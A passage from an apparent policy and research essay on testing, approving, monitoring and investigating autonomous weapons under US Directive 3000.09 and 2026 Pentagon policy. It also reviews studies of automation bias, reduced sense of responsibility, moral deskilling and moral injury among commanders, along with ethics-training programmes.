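Under the directive, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. New countermeasures can therefore put a weapon outside its approval even if its software stays the same. If every enemy tank now carries a canvas roof, for example, the earlier trials against bare tanks are much less useful for predicting how the weapon will perform.

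The word "substantially" causes trouble because small changes can add up. Suppose the software mistakes one lorry in 2,000 for a tank, and engineers release ten updates that each raise that rate by 15 per cent. No affordable test would detect a single 15 per cent increase in so low a rate, but together the ten updates would quadruple it to one in 500. Testers should therefore compare every new version with the version that the officials approved, as well as with the one before it.

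For smaller changes, the directive relies on a table of the weapon's "operating states" that shows which state can follow which. The munition's states might include searching, diving, link lost and disarmed. If an update lets the munition go from "link lost" back to "searching" when the radio link returns, it adds a new transition between existing states, and the munition might start searching for targets again after drifting over a village. The Pentagon's test office may order a new operational test of the whole weapon when this table changes. Automated tests should also confirm after each update that safety features still work.

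The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon quickly. This is valuable if the weapon has started attacking buses, but a quick repair can introduce another fault. An army could let engineers release an urgent update after a short check if it only makes the weapon attack less, for example by raising the threshold for an attack. Any update that lets the weapon attack something new should wait for full tests. The army also needs to warn commanders about the urgent updates, because soldiers may be relying on the weapon to stop a tank that it will now ignore.

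### Watching the weapon in service

The services must monitor a fielded weapon for changes that call for more tests. The test office, which lost most of its staff in 2025, sets the standards for the data the services collect.

Monitoring can begin well before anyone comes to harm. Suppose that in trials 2 per cent of the vehicles the munition detected were of a type its software was not built to recognise. If that share rises to 9 per cent in the munition's second month of war, its surroundings have changed, and the error rates measured in trials may no longer hold. Engineers should also track how often the radio link drops and how many civilian vehicles score just below the threshold.

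Records of wrong dives that operators stop are especially useful. If operators stop 95 per cent of wrong dives, there will be 19 near misses for every civilian vehicle that the munition hits, and an army that records only the hits misses most of the evidence. But the stopped dives include only mistakes that an operator recognised, so somebody who did not take part should also review a sample of the dives that went ahead.

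The approving official should decide in advance how many mistakes are too many, because otherwise a unit that likes the weapon can explain away each one as bad luck. Suppose 100 searches each encounter 60 large civilian vehicles and no tank. At the permitted error rate, the munition would begin about three wrong dives on average. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so the official might suspend use at eight.

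If an autonomous weapon strikes a bus, officials should warn other units with the same software within hours, without waiting for statistics. They should also stop launches in similar conditions until engineers understand what happened. A second accident can come quickly, as it did with the Patriot missile system in 2003.

### Investigating a strike that goes wrong

The directive has no section on investigations, which fall under more general rules, including the Pentagon's policy on reporting possible violations of the law of war. A software error may not look like a violation if everyone used the software carefully, and a near miss certainly will not. The approval for the munition should therefore include its own requirement to report both.

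Investigators first need to preserve the records, including the munition's radio log, the operator's screen, the software version, the commander's order and whatever the unit knew about traffic. They can then run the same images through that software and through the version officials approved to see whether an update caused the mistake. They should also show the video to other operators without telling them the result. If eight in ten would have let the dive continue, it is unfair to blame the operator who did, and the display needs to be improved.

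The directive usefully defines a weapon's "failure" broadly, counting human error, confusing displays, jamming and decoys among the causes. Investigators using that definition could not dismiss an accident like the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 just because the computer had worked as designed.

Investigators also need some independence from the people they are judging, which the American officers who investigated the Vincennes did not have. An army will seldom let an enemy join its inquiry, but it can appoint people from outside the unit and the weapons project, and accept evidence from local witnesses and aid groups. It can also publish the findings that do not help an enemy defeat the weapon, so that the families of the dead, who most need an explanation, receive one.

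### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No update appears to have been made public by early December, although the department could have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 text therefore seems to be the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say how a new one would change the rules on testing or training.

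The memorandum directs agencies to test AI rigorously, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods and to develop a training curriculum on AI's abilities and limits. It also proposes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. None of this sets a level of reliability for weapons. One clause says that no company may be able to disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with updates, because the munition's manufacturer could not quietly release new software. The clause also limits the power of a supplier such as Anthropic to enforce its own restrictions.

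Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later. He worried that a rapid update would put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the department would protect them if the new rules shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April, anticipates weapons that would need such rules. According to NDTV, it says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. It says more about reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson listed among the revision's main changes. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so a supplier or a member of Congress without access to the revision cannot check whether the munition's planned use fits current doctrine.

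### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

The clearest attempt to speed up approval concerns weapons that shoot down or jam drones. Many of these are exempt from the senior review, so the ordinary approvals are the main check on them. Brandi Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his instructions in November.

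According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and use earlier test data and approvals for comparable decisions. They should give temporary or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyer has the necessary information. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

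Much of this is sensible. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and a second review of an identical weapon would teach them little. Each obstacle must have a named owner and a deadline. Ten days is enough for a lawyer to read a good file on a familiar jammer, and the ten days start only when the information is complete, so the lawyer can still ask for missing results.

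The word "comparable" is risky because a gun that performed safely at a desert base may not do so beside an airport, where small aircraft fly low and missed shots fall on houses. Officials who refuse a request must write down their reasons and send them to the counter-drone task force, but no such duty appears in the release for those who approve one. A tired official with a doubtful file can therefore avoid extra work by approving it. Requiring a short written reason for approvals too would take little effort and would help investigators later.

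### Lives lost to delay

Hegseth's argument that delay leads to deaths is strongest for counter-drone weapons. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in September, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The newspaper also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. An army that spends a year perfecting its defence against drones may lose soldiers to them every month of that year.

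Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base and a new gun would prevent one of those deaths. Six more months of testing would then mean six more deaths. Suppose also that the tests have a one in five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise lead the gun to shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard, so that on average the tests would save 2.4 lives. On these invented figures, the army should field the gun now.

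The same calculation can favor delaying the munition. The army already has artillery that can stop tanks, so fewer soldiers would die because of a delay. The fault might kill 50 people on a bus who, unlike the soldiers at the base, gain nothing from the weapon. Every copy of the software would have the same fault.

The one-in-five figure is the weakest part of either calculation, because nobody knows how likely a hidden fault is until somebody has looked for it. A manager who is sure that the tests will find nothing can always calculate that they are a waste of time. As a middle course between waiting and fielding the gun everywhere, the army could use it at once at bases without helicopters, or keep helicopters away from it, while testing continues. Conditional approval under the counter-drone policy could work this way if somebody makes sure that it is temporary.

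Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, denies that responsibility and speed are opposed. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), he equates responsible AI with AI that works in operations. He is right that a weapon is no use to a commander if it hits the wrong things. But some tests protect only people on the other side of the front, and those running a hurried programme will be most tempted to drop these tests.

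### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots to all the services. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January.

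The new command's legal basis is unsettled. Vincent wrote that a new command needs authorisation by statute. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says instead that the president can create the command under existing law and then notify Congress, although the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is uncertain. The fallback in the planners' memo is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

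The command would matter to the munition mainly through its effect on testing. According to Greenberg Traurig, the office preparing the command will try out a way of buying weapons that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together and emphasises rapid testing. Soldiers could then tell engineers about an unreadable display in days instead of months. People outside the command should still run the final test.

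### What ten projects told the auditors

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how Pentagon projects apply the department's own principles. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, out of the 378 it had reported by February. They asked about the department's six "tenets" for responsible AI, which cover areas such as oversight, testing and requirements.

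Most of the ten had taken at least some first steps. But according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials told the auditors that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system operationally, which may be the most reassuring of the three answers, since a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. The other four may have looked and found none, or may not have looked.

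In February, the central office for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Its working council, where the services compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration might have eased. By April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and that the department agreed to both.

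Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the plan, and officials must verify this at both senior reviews, even though the tenets come from a memo and not a binding instruction. Officials are therefore checking weapons against a plan that is little more than half carried out. The meaning of responsible AI is also changing. GAO notes that a strategy of January 2026 links it to models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, which is a very different concern from whether a weapon can recognise an object such as a bus.

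Ten answers are too few to show how common these problems are. GAO did not select the projects at random, and even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The projects range from target recognition to surveillance and decision support, so few conclusions apply to weapons that attack by themselves. Some projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the plan for monitoring. The officials were describing their own work, and one who reports that the requirements match the tenets may be wrong. A project that fell short on paper may still have a good weapon. To find out, GAO would have to compare the answers with test records, which is a harder and probably more secret audit.

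### What states want from Geneva

International rules could make other armies do some of this work too. The Geneva talks, which the states extended in 2026, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not binding and contain no figures. The principles keep people responsible for decisions to use these weapons, repeat the duty to review new weapons, and make risk assessment part of design and testing.

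The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any others whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Tests would then help determine whether a weapon was legal, and a state that had not tested the munition in snow could hardly claim to predict its effects there. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and requires meaningful human control over the rest.

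Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and has opposed a binding treaty. The United States has also relied on existing law, but has done more to promote voluntary standards. Its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which other states can join, calls for rigorous testing, training and oversight by senior officials.

A treaty would be hard to verify because two munitions that look identical can run different software, and an inspector cannot see from the outside whether one waits for an operator. Inspectors could more easily check whether a state has a review process, trains its operators and investigates accidents. Russia and the United States could accept exchanging this information without giving up their objections to a ban, though neither would likely share test results that show how to fool its weapons.

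## What delegating target decisions does to commanders

Most safeguards for autonomous weapons, including those states have discussed in Geneva, rely on a careful person to launch and supervise the weapon. But delegating decisions about targets may change that person. Commanders and operators may accept a machine's mistakes without enough checking, which is called automation bias. They may feel less strongly that they caused a death. They may lose moral skill, the ability to judge hard cases, because they seldom use it. And some may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or allowed something wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on automation bias but very few on the loss of moral skill.

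### Accepting a machine's mistakes

Checking takes effort, and people tend to skip it when it rarely finds anything. An operator who has watched 200 correct dives on tanks has little reason to check the next one closely. Better software can therefore make people worse at catching the mistakes that remain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people missed more mistakes when software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

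An operator shows automation bias by letting a munition dive on a bus because the screen labels the bus as armoured, or by missing a column of refugees because the screen has flagged nothing. People can also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example. Its crew did disregard correct data, but Kahn and colleagues are wrong that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner.

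In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

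People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise because the sample included few experts. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

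In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They estimate that when the AI was wrong and participants could see enough to know it, cadets followed its advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while whether the adviser was human made little difference. The response to testing is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders to base their trust on test results.

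Military education may not explain the gap. The army had selected these cadets, they volunteered for the study for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. The civilians also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 77 per cent for the cadets. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused it.

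They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion the larger problem. That figure is doubtful because it should cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or about 519 rounds, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, and so had nothing to change, would count as having rejected good advice.

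### When people cannot check the advice

Participants deferred much more readily in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Each participant saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that a mistake could kill children. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

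| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the online experiment, participants did worse than chance after hearing the robot disagree. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to a robot that is right more often, but the participants were mistaken in assuming that this robot was good at the task. They rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They never learned which answers had been right, so they could not discover their error. Commanders are in a similar position if nobody inspects the wreckage after a strike.

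Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit soldiers, and they stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. The task tested memory, and participants could not look at the marked picture again. The reversal rates can't be compared directly with Horowitz and Kahn's figures, which include rounds where the adviser agreed with the participant.

Australian researchers found no such effect when people could see the scene clearly. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed participants simulated battlefields, some with people and objects labelled by software, and asked whether they would shoot. The labels neither significantly improved nor worsened decisions in simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes.

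In the laboratory experiment, participants who kept their answer against the robot's advice had started with an average confidence of 66 per cent, while those who changed it to follow the robot had started at 49 per cent. An operator watching a tank cross an open field at noon may therefore need no protection from automation bias. The danger is greatest when the video is grainy and shot at dusk, when the software is also most likely to be wrong.

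Time pressure can also make it harder to notice errors in automated advice. In an experiment reported by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, people directing uncrewed vehicles with such advice noticed fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds for each decision than when they had 25.

People seem more sceptical when a machine offers openly moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military dilemmas, one participant wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness", and none mentioned following it blindly. Self-reports are weak evidence, since people who defer out of habit may not notice that they do. The difference still matters for weapons, because the munition's display only labels a vehicle as armoured and never recommends a killing. An operator who would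 reject a computer's moral opinion may accept that label without thinking.

### What officers said about Lavender

The best-known claim that people approved a machine's targets with hardly any checking concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported this in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent were correct and then approved the lists for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

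The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records.

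If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Checking that a target was male could catch an error only if the software had picked out a woman or a woman had the targeted man's phone. An officer who checked nothing else would not have caught more errors even with ten minutes. Under the munition's requirements, its operators also have 20 seconds, which may be enough to recognise a bus, but no one can see from the air whether a man belongs to an armed group.

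A rule can replace a judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, as it can with Lavender, which is a decision-support system. Lavender's error rate, however, is no guide to how well other software recognises tanks. If commanders decide that 90 per cent accuracy is good enough and order quick reviews, an analyst who approves a wrong name may be following the procedure rather than showing bias. Warning analysts about automation bias would then do little good, because the commanders made the important decision when they set the rule. With an autonomous weapon, that rule is the score at which the software attacks, and there may be no analyst between the score and the strike.

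### Feeling less responsible

Psychologists call the feeling of having caused something by one's own action the "sense of agency". A commander who feels that the machine caused a strike may take less care over the next one, even though a weaker sense of agency does not reduce the commander's legal or moral responsibility.

Armies weakened this feeling long before they had AI. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar (2025) scanned the brains of civilians and officer cadets while they decided whether to harm another person, sometimes freely and sometimes under orders. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* explains that the signs of agency were weaker when people followed orders. Caspar found no significant difference between civilians and cadets, so being an officer cadet apparently neither reduced the effect nor increased it, although the study could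 have missed a small difference.

An earlier study by Caspar and colleagues, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), is closer to the position of someone who launches a weapon. Participants could earn money by having another person receive painful shocks. Brain areas involved in empathy responded less when participants ordered a shock, or merely passed on the order, than when they delivered the shock themselves. In a second experiment, commanders did not have a stronger sense of agency than people who relayed orders, whether a human or a robot delivered the shock. Some of the loss may therefore come from being one step removed from the act, as a commander who sends soldiers also is.

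Salatino and colleagues measured the effect of AI advice on 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each played a drone pilot who had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios, attacking was clearly right or clearly wrong. In the morally difficult ones, attacking might kill civilians, but holding back might endanger allied troops. After seeing the outcome, participants rated from −100 to 100 how responsible they felt for their decision.

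The average responsibility rating was 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. It was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with four. These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The only effect on attacks that the researchers report came from the type of scenario, although they had also expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI and decide differently. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clear cases for attack, 60 per cent of the difficult cases and 2 per cent of the clear cases against. The experiment therefore shows that AI advice can slightly weaken officers' sense of responsibility, but it does not show that advice makes them readier to kill.

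### The screen as a moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in the 2000s that the design of a screen can put psychological distance between operators and the people they kill. She called such an interface a "moral buffer". A target that appears as an icon, in software that looks like an office program, may not feel like a person. This distance grows if the software also recommends the target, because the operator can then shift some of the blame to the computer. Such screens help people work quickly, and Cummings did not want to abolish them, but she wanted designers to consider what they hide.

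Her argument draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist told volunteers to give what they believed were severe electric shocks to another man. About 65 per cent continued to the highest shock when the man was in another room, but only 30 per cent did so when they had to press his hand onto a shock plate. The experiments showed that distance from the victim mattered, but they did not test the effect of screen design.

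Holbrook and colleagues came closer to testing the interface itself. In their online experiment, some participants worked with a robot that had a face, gestures and a conversational voice, and others with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. People reversed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with the humanlike robot and 65 per cent with the plain machine, so the humanlike interface made them slightly more obedient, as Cummings would expect. But the experiment did not test whether people would care more about the target if the screen showed it in more detail.

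A designer could test that with the munition. One group of officers would see only a red symbol marked "armoured", and another would also see the video and the houses nearby. If both groups had the same facts in writing but the first approved more strikes near houses, the symbol would be acting as a buffer. If the second group approved fewer only because the video contained extra information, the cause would be ignorance, not moral distance.

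### The case for distance

Distance may also improve judgment. Ronald Arkin's point that robots do not act out of fear or revenge applies in part to a commander who is safe and far from the soldiers who have just been killed. An intelligence officer who spoke about Lavender told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier."

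In a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to report having mistreated civilians. Anger may not have been the cause, since soldiers who had seen the worst fighting were both angrier and more often in a position to do harm. Stress may also have contributed to the misreported altitude aboard the Vincennes.

Being close to the victims does not guarantee restraint either. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite an Australian inquiry that in 2020 found credible evidence that 25 soldiers were involved in unlawfully killing 39 prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan. The soldiers could see their victims clearly, no software had selected them, and the inquiry did not attribute the killings to the heat of battle.

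The officer's remark also shows the flaw in the argument, because killing became easier and would have been just as easy if the name on the list had been wrong. Calm helps commanders who use it to check the target, but not those who stop checking because the decision no longer hurts. Participants in both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments were less willing to reverse an answer when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. This suggests a reluctance to kill, which a good system would preserve while removing the fear.

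Armies can get some of the benefit without delegating target decisions. A rested officer at headquarters can review a strike that soldiers under fire have requested, if there is enough time.

### Losing the skill of judging

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor follows Aristotle in treating good moral judgment as something people acquire by practice, not by memorising rules. Young officers learn to tell a threat from a frightened family by facing many such situations, seeing the results of their choices and watching better officers. If autonomous weapons take over those situations, officers get less practice. Vallor called the resulting loss of skill moral deskilling, by analogy with factory machines that took over the work through which craftsmen had learned their craft.

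The loss might not appear for many years, because the generals who first use autonomous weapons will have developed their judgment in earlier wars. Their successors might have spent their early careers watching screens, and would then lack the experience to decide when to trust such a weapon and when to forbid it. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson raises a related worry that over-reliance on decision-support software could weaken the moral reasoning of leaders at the highest level.

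Delegation could also have the opposite effect. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, expects AI to take over dull, dirty and dangerous tasks and free people for more demanding ones. Vallor herself has written that technology can improve moral skills as well as erode them. A commander who no longer has to find tanks on a screen could spend the time considering whether destroying a particular tank is worth the risk to a village. But commanders will not think harder about each strike if the army uses the time saved to give them five times as many to approve.

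The analogy with a craft also has limits, because a lathe operator can learn by spoiling metal, but no one wants officers to learn by causing wrongful deaths. Officers have always acquired some of their judgment from history, argument and exercises, and they can still do so when weapons are autonomous.

A direct test of moral deskilling would have to follow officers for years and compare those who delegate with those who do not. The experiments with cadets and officers measured decisions in a single session, so they could not have detected it. The closest evidence concerns other skills. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to the two periods at random, so other changes may have contributed to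 the drop. Spotting a growth also depends on perception, and there is no proof that a sense of proportion fades in the same way.

John Hawley similarly complained that Patriot crews had too little practice at judging tracks, which suggests that at least the skill of identifying targets can decline. Vallor's argument is plausible enough to justify an army measuring its officers' judgment now, with realistic cases, and again every few years. Without a first measurement, the army could not tell later whether that judgment had declined.

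### Living with a wrongful strike

*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a US Navy officer's article on autonomous weapons, distinguishes two kinds of moral injury. The first, described by the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues, comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs. The second, described by the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, comes from a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. Either can lead to guilt, shame, loss of trust and suicide. Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but PTSD centres on fear and typically involves flashbacks and a constant state of alarm.

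Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury, because soldiers who do not choose the victims will not feel that they killed them. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, mentions this possible benefit but asks what sort of people we would become if we left the moral burden of war to machines. Alexander doubts that the burden would disappear, arguing that people who work closely with a machine become "enmeshed" with it and feel that its acts are partly theirs. Marines learn to think of a rifle as part of themselves, and soldiers grow attached to robots they work with. Officers also feel burdened by what their troops do out of sight, even though they cannot control every soldier.

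Alexander presents this as a theory, and few people have used the weapons it concerns. The experiments on agency suggest that the tie might be weaker than he fears, since people felt somewhat less responsible when a machine advised them. But an average difference of six points in a simulation is a poor guide to how one officer will feel after killing a family. Both effects could also occur in the same person, who might feel little at the launch and a great deal on seeing the bodies.

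Drone crews are the nearest real comparison. US Air Force researchers reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators had serious symptoms of PTSD, lower than the rates they cited for troops returning from deployment. Safety from enemy fire could explain the lower rate, but a PTSD questionnaire may miss people who suffer mainly from guilt. Drone crews choose their targets and often watch them for days. The munition's operator might see a vehicle for 20 seconds, and the commander might never see it, so they could fare better or worse than drone crews.

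Alexander also draws on what philosophers call moral luck. Suppose two commanders launch the same type of munition over similar farmland after equally careful checks. One munition destroys a tank and the other hits a bus. Neither commander acted worse, but the one whose munition hit the bus may feel guilty for life. Telling them the software was at fault may not help much, because they still chose to launch the munition.

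Shay's kind of injury is easier for an army to prevent. A commander has to trust the testers, lawyers and officials who approved the weapon, and cannot check their work in the field. If the munition kills the passengers because of a fault that testers had found and officials had kept quiet, the commander has to live with the deaths and with knowing that the people in charge allowed them.

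## Training commanders to use autonomous weapons

A commander cannot repeat the work of the testers and lawyers, but can learn enough about it to judge when to rely on an autonomous weapon. Armies taught ethics long before they had such weapons, and a few researchers have measured the effects of that teaching. Nobody in their studies used an autonomous weapon, so the results are evidence about ethics training in general.

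### Ninety minutes of ethics training in Iraq

US Army surveys in 2006 and 2007 found that fewer than half of the soldiers in Iraq would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The general commanding a multinational division there then ordered a course in battlefield ethics. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes the course and its results in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

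Soldiers had complained about slide presentations, so the course used short clips from war films. In one, from *Platoon*, a unit searches a village just after a fight. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each leader used a script of questions and linked them to what the unit was facing. The course took 60 to 90 minutes.

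The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the course with 421 surveyed three to four months after it.

| What soldiers said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Attitudes* | | |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 59% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 39% | 27% |
| *Their own conduct* | | |
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 30% | 21% |
| Damaged private property needlessly | 14% | 5% |
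| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6% | 3% |
| *The conduct of others* | | |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 9% | 3% |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3% | 3% |

The changes in attitude were large and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on conduct is more mixed. The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, and reports of ignored rules barely changed. All the evidence comes from what soldiers said about themselves and their comrades. Although the surveys were anonymous, soldiers whose leaders have just explained what they expect may be less willing to admit to misconduct such as breaking a door.

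The study had no comparison group without training. Warner and colleagues reply that conduct elsewhere in Iraq tended to get worse the longer soldiers had been there, so one would expect it to worsen rather than improve. But the fighting may have eased after the course, and heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. The share of soldiers who had been attacked or ambushed was almost the same in both surveys, at 50 and 51 per cent. If that question covered the whole deployment, as its wording suggests, the second group had been at risk for about three times as long.

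The study is still good evidence that a short course can change what soldiers say they would do, but weaker evidence that it changes how they act.

### From the classroom to a field exercise

Researchers in Switzerland tested a longer course, in which members of the armed forces spent a week working through moral dilemmas. Participants became better at noticing moral issues, analysing a situation, finding alternatives and justifying a decision, and a later test suggested that these gains had lasted. The researchers did not assign people to the course at random. They measured reasoning, which is closer to a commander's work than the attitudes recorded in a survey, but they did not measure conduct in the field.

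The Jubilee Centre's *Soldiers of Character* (2023) is less encouraging about professional training in general. Junior officers in the British Army had their lowest scores on moral dilemmas in the period after this training, though other differences between officers at that stage and the rest could explain this. Officers also scored better at recognising the worst action, which the centre suggests may reflect too much emphasis on avoiding risk. They found it harder to balance compassion for others against the mission, as a commander must when launching a munition near a village.

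Canada has put moral problems into field exercises, where instructors can watch what people do. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, describe Exercise Maple Guardian, a three-week rehearsal for troops going to Afghanistan. During a patrol, soldiers might come across a woman being beaten or hear that Afghan police were stealing. Controllers checked whether people at every level reported the incident or dealt with it properly. If they didn't, the controllers could repeat the event, add another or stop the exercise to talk to the unit's leaders.

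This is the only one of these programmes built around observed conduct. Thompson and Jetly argue for the method but give no figures on whether conduct improved. They also warn that training people to notice moral problems may make some of them more vulnerable to distress, at least at first.

### Learning the test record

A course for the munition's commanders could combine the leader involvement used in the Iraq training, the dilemmas used in the Swiss training and the field exercise used in the Canadian training. It would have to begin by teaching commanders about the munition itself, since none of those three programs needed to cover a particular machine.

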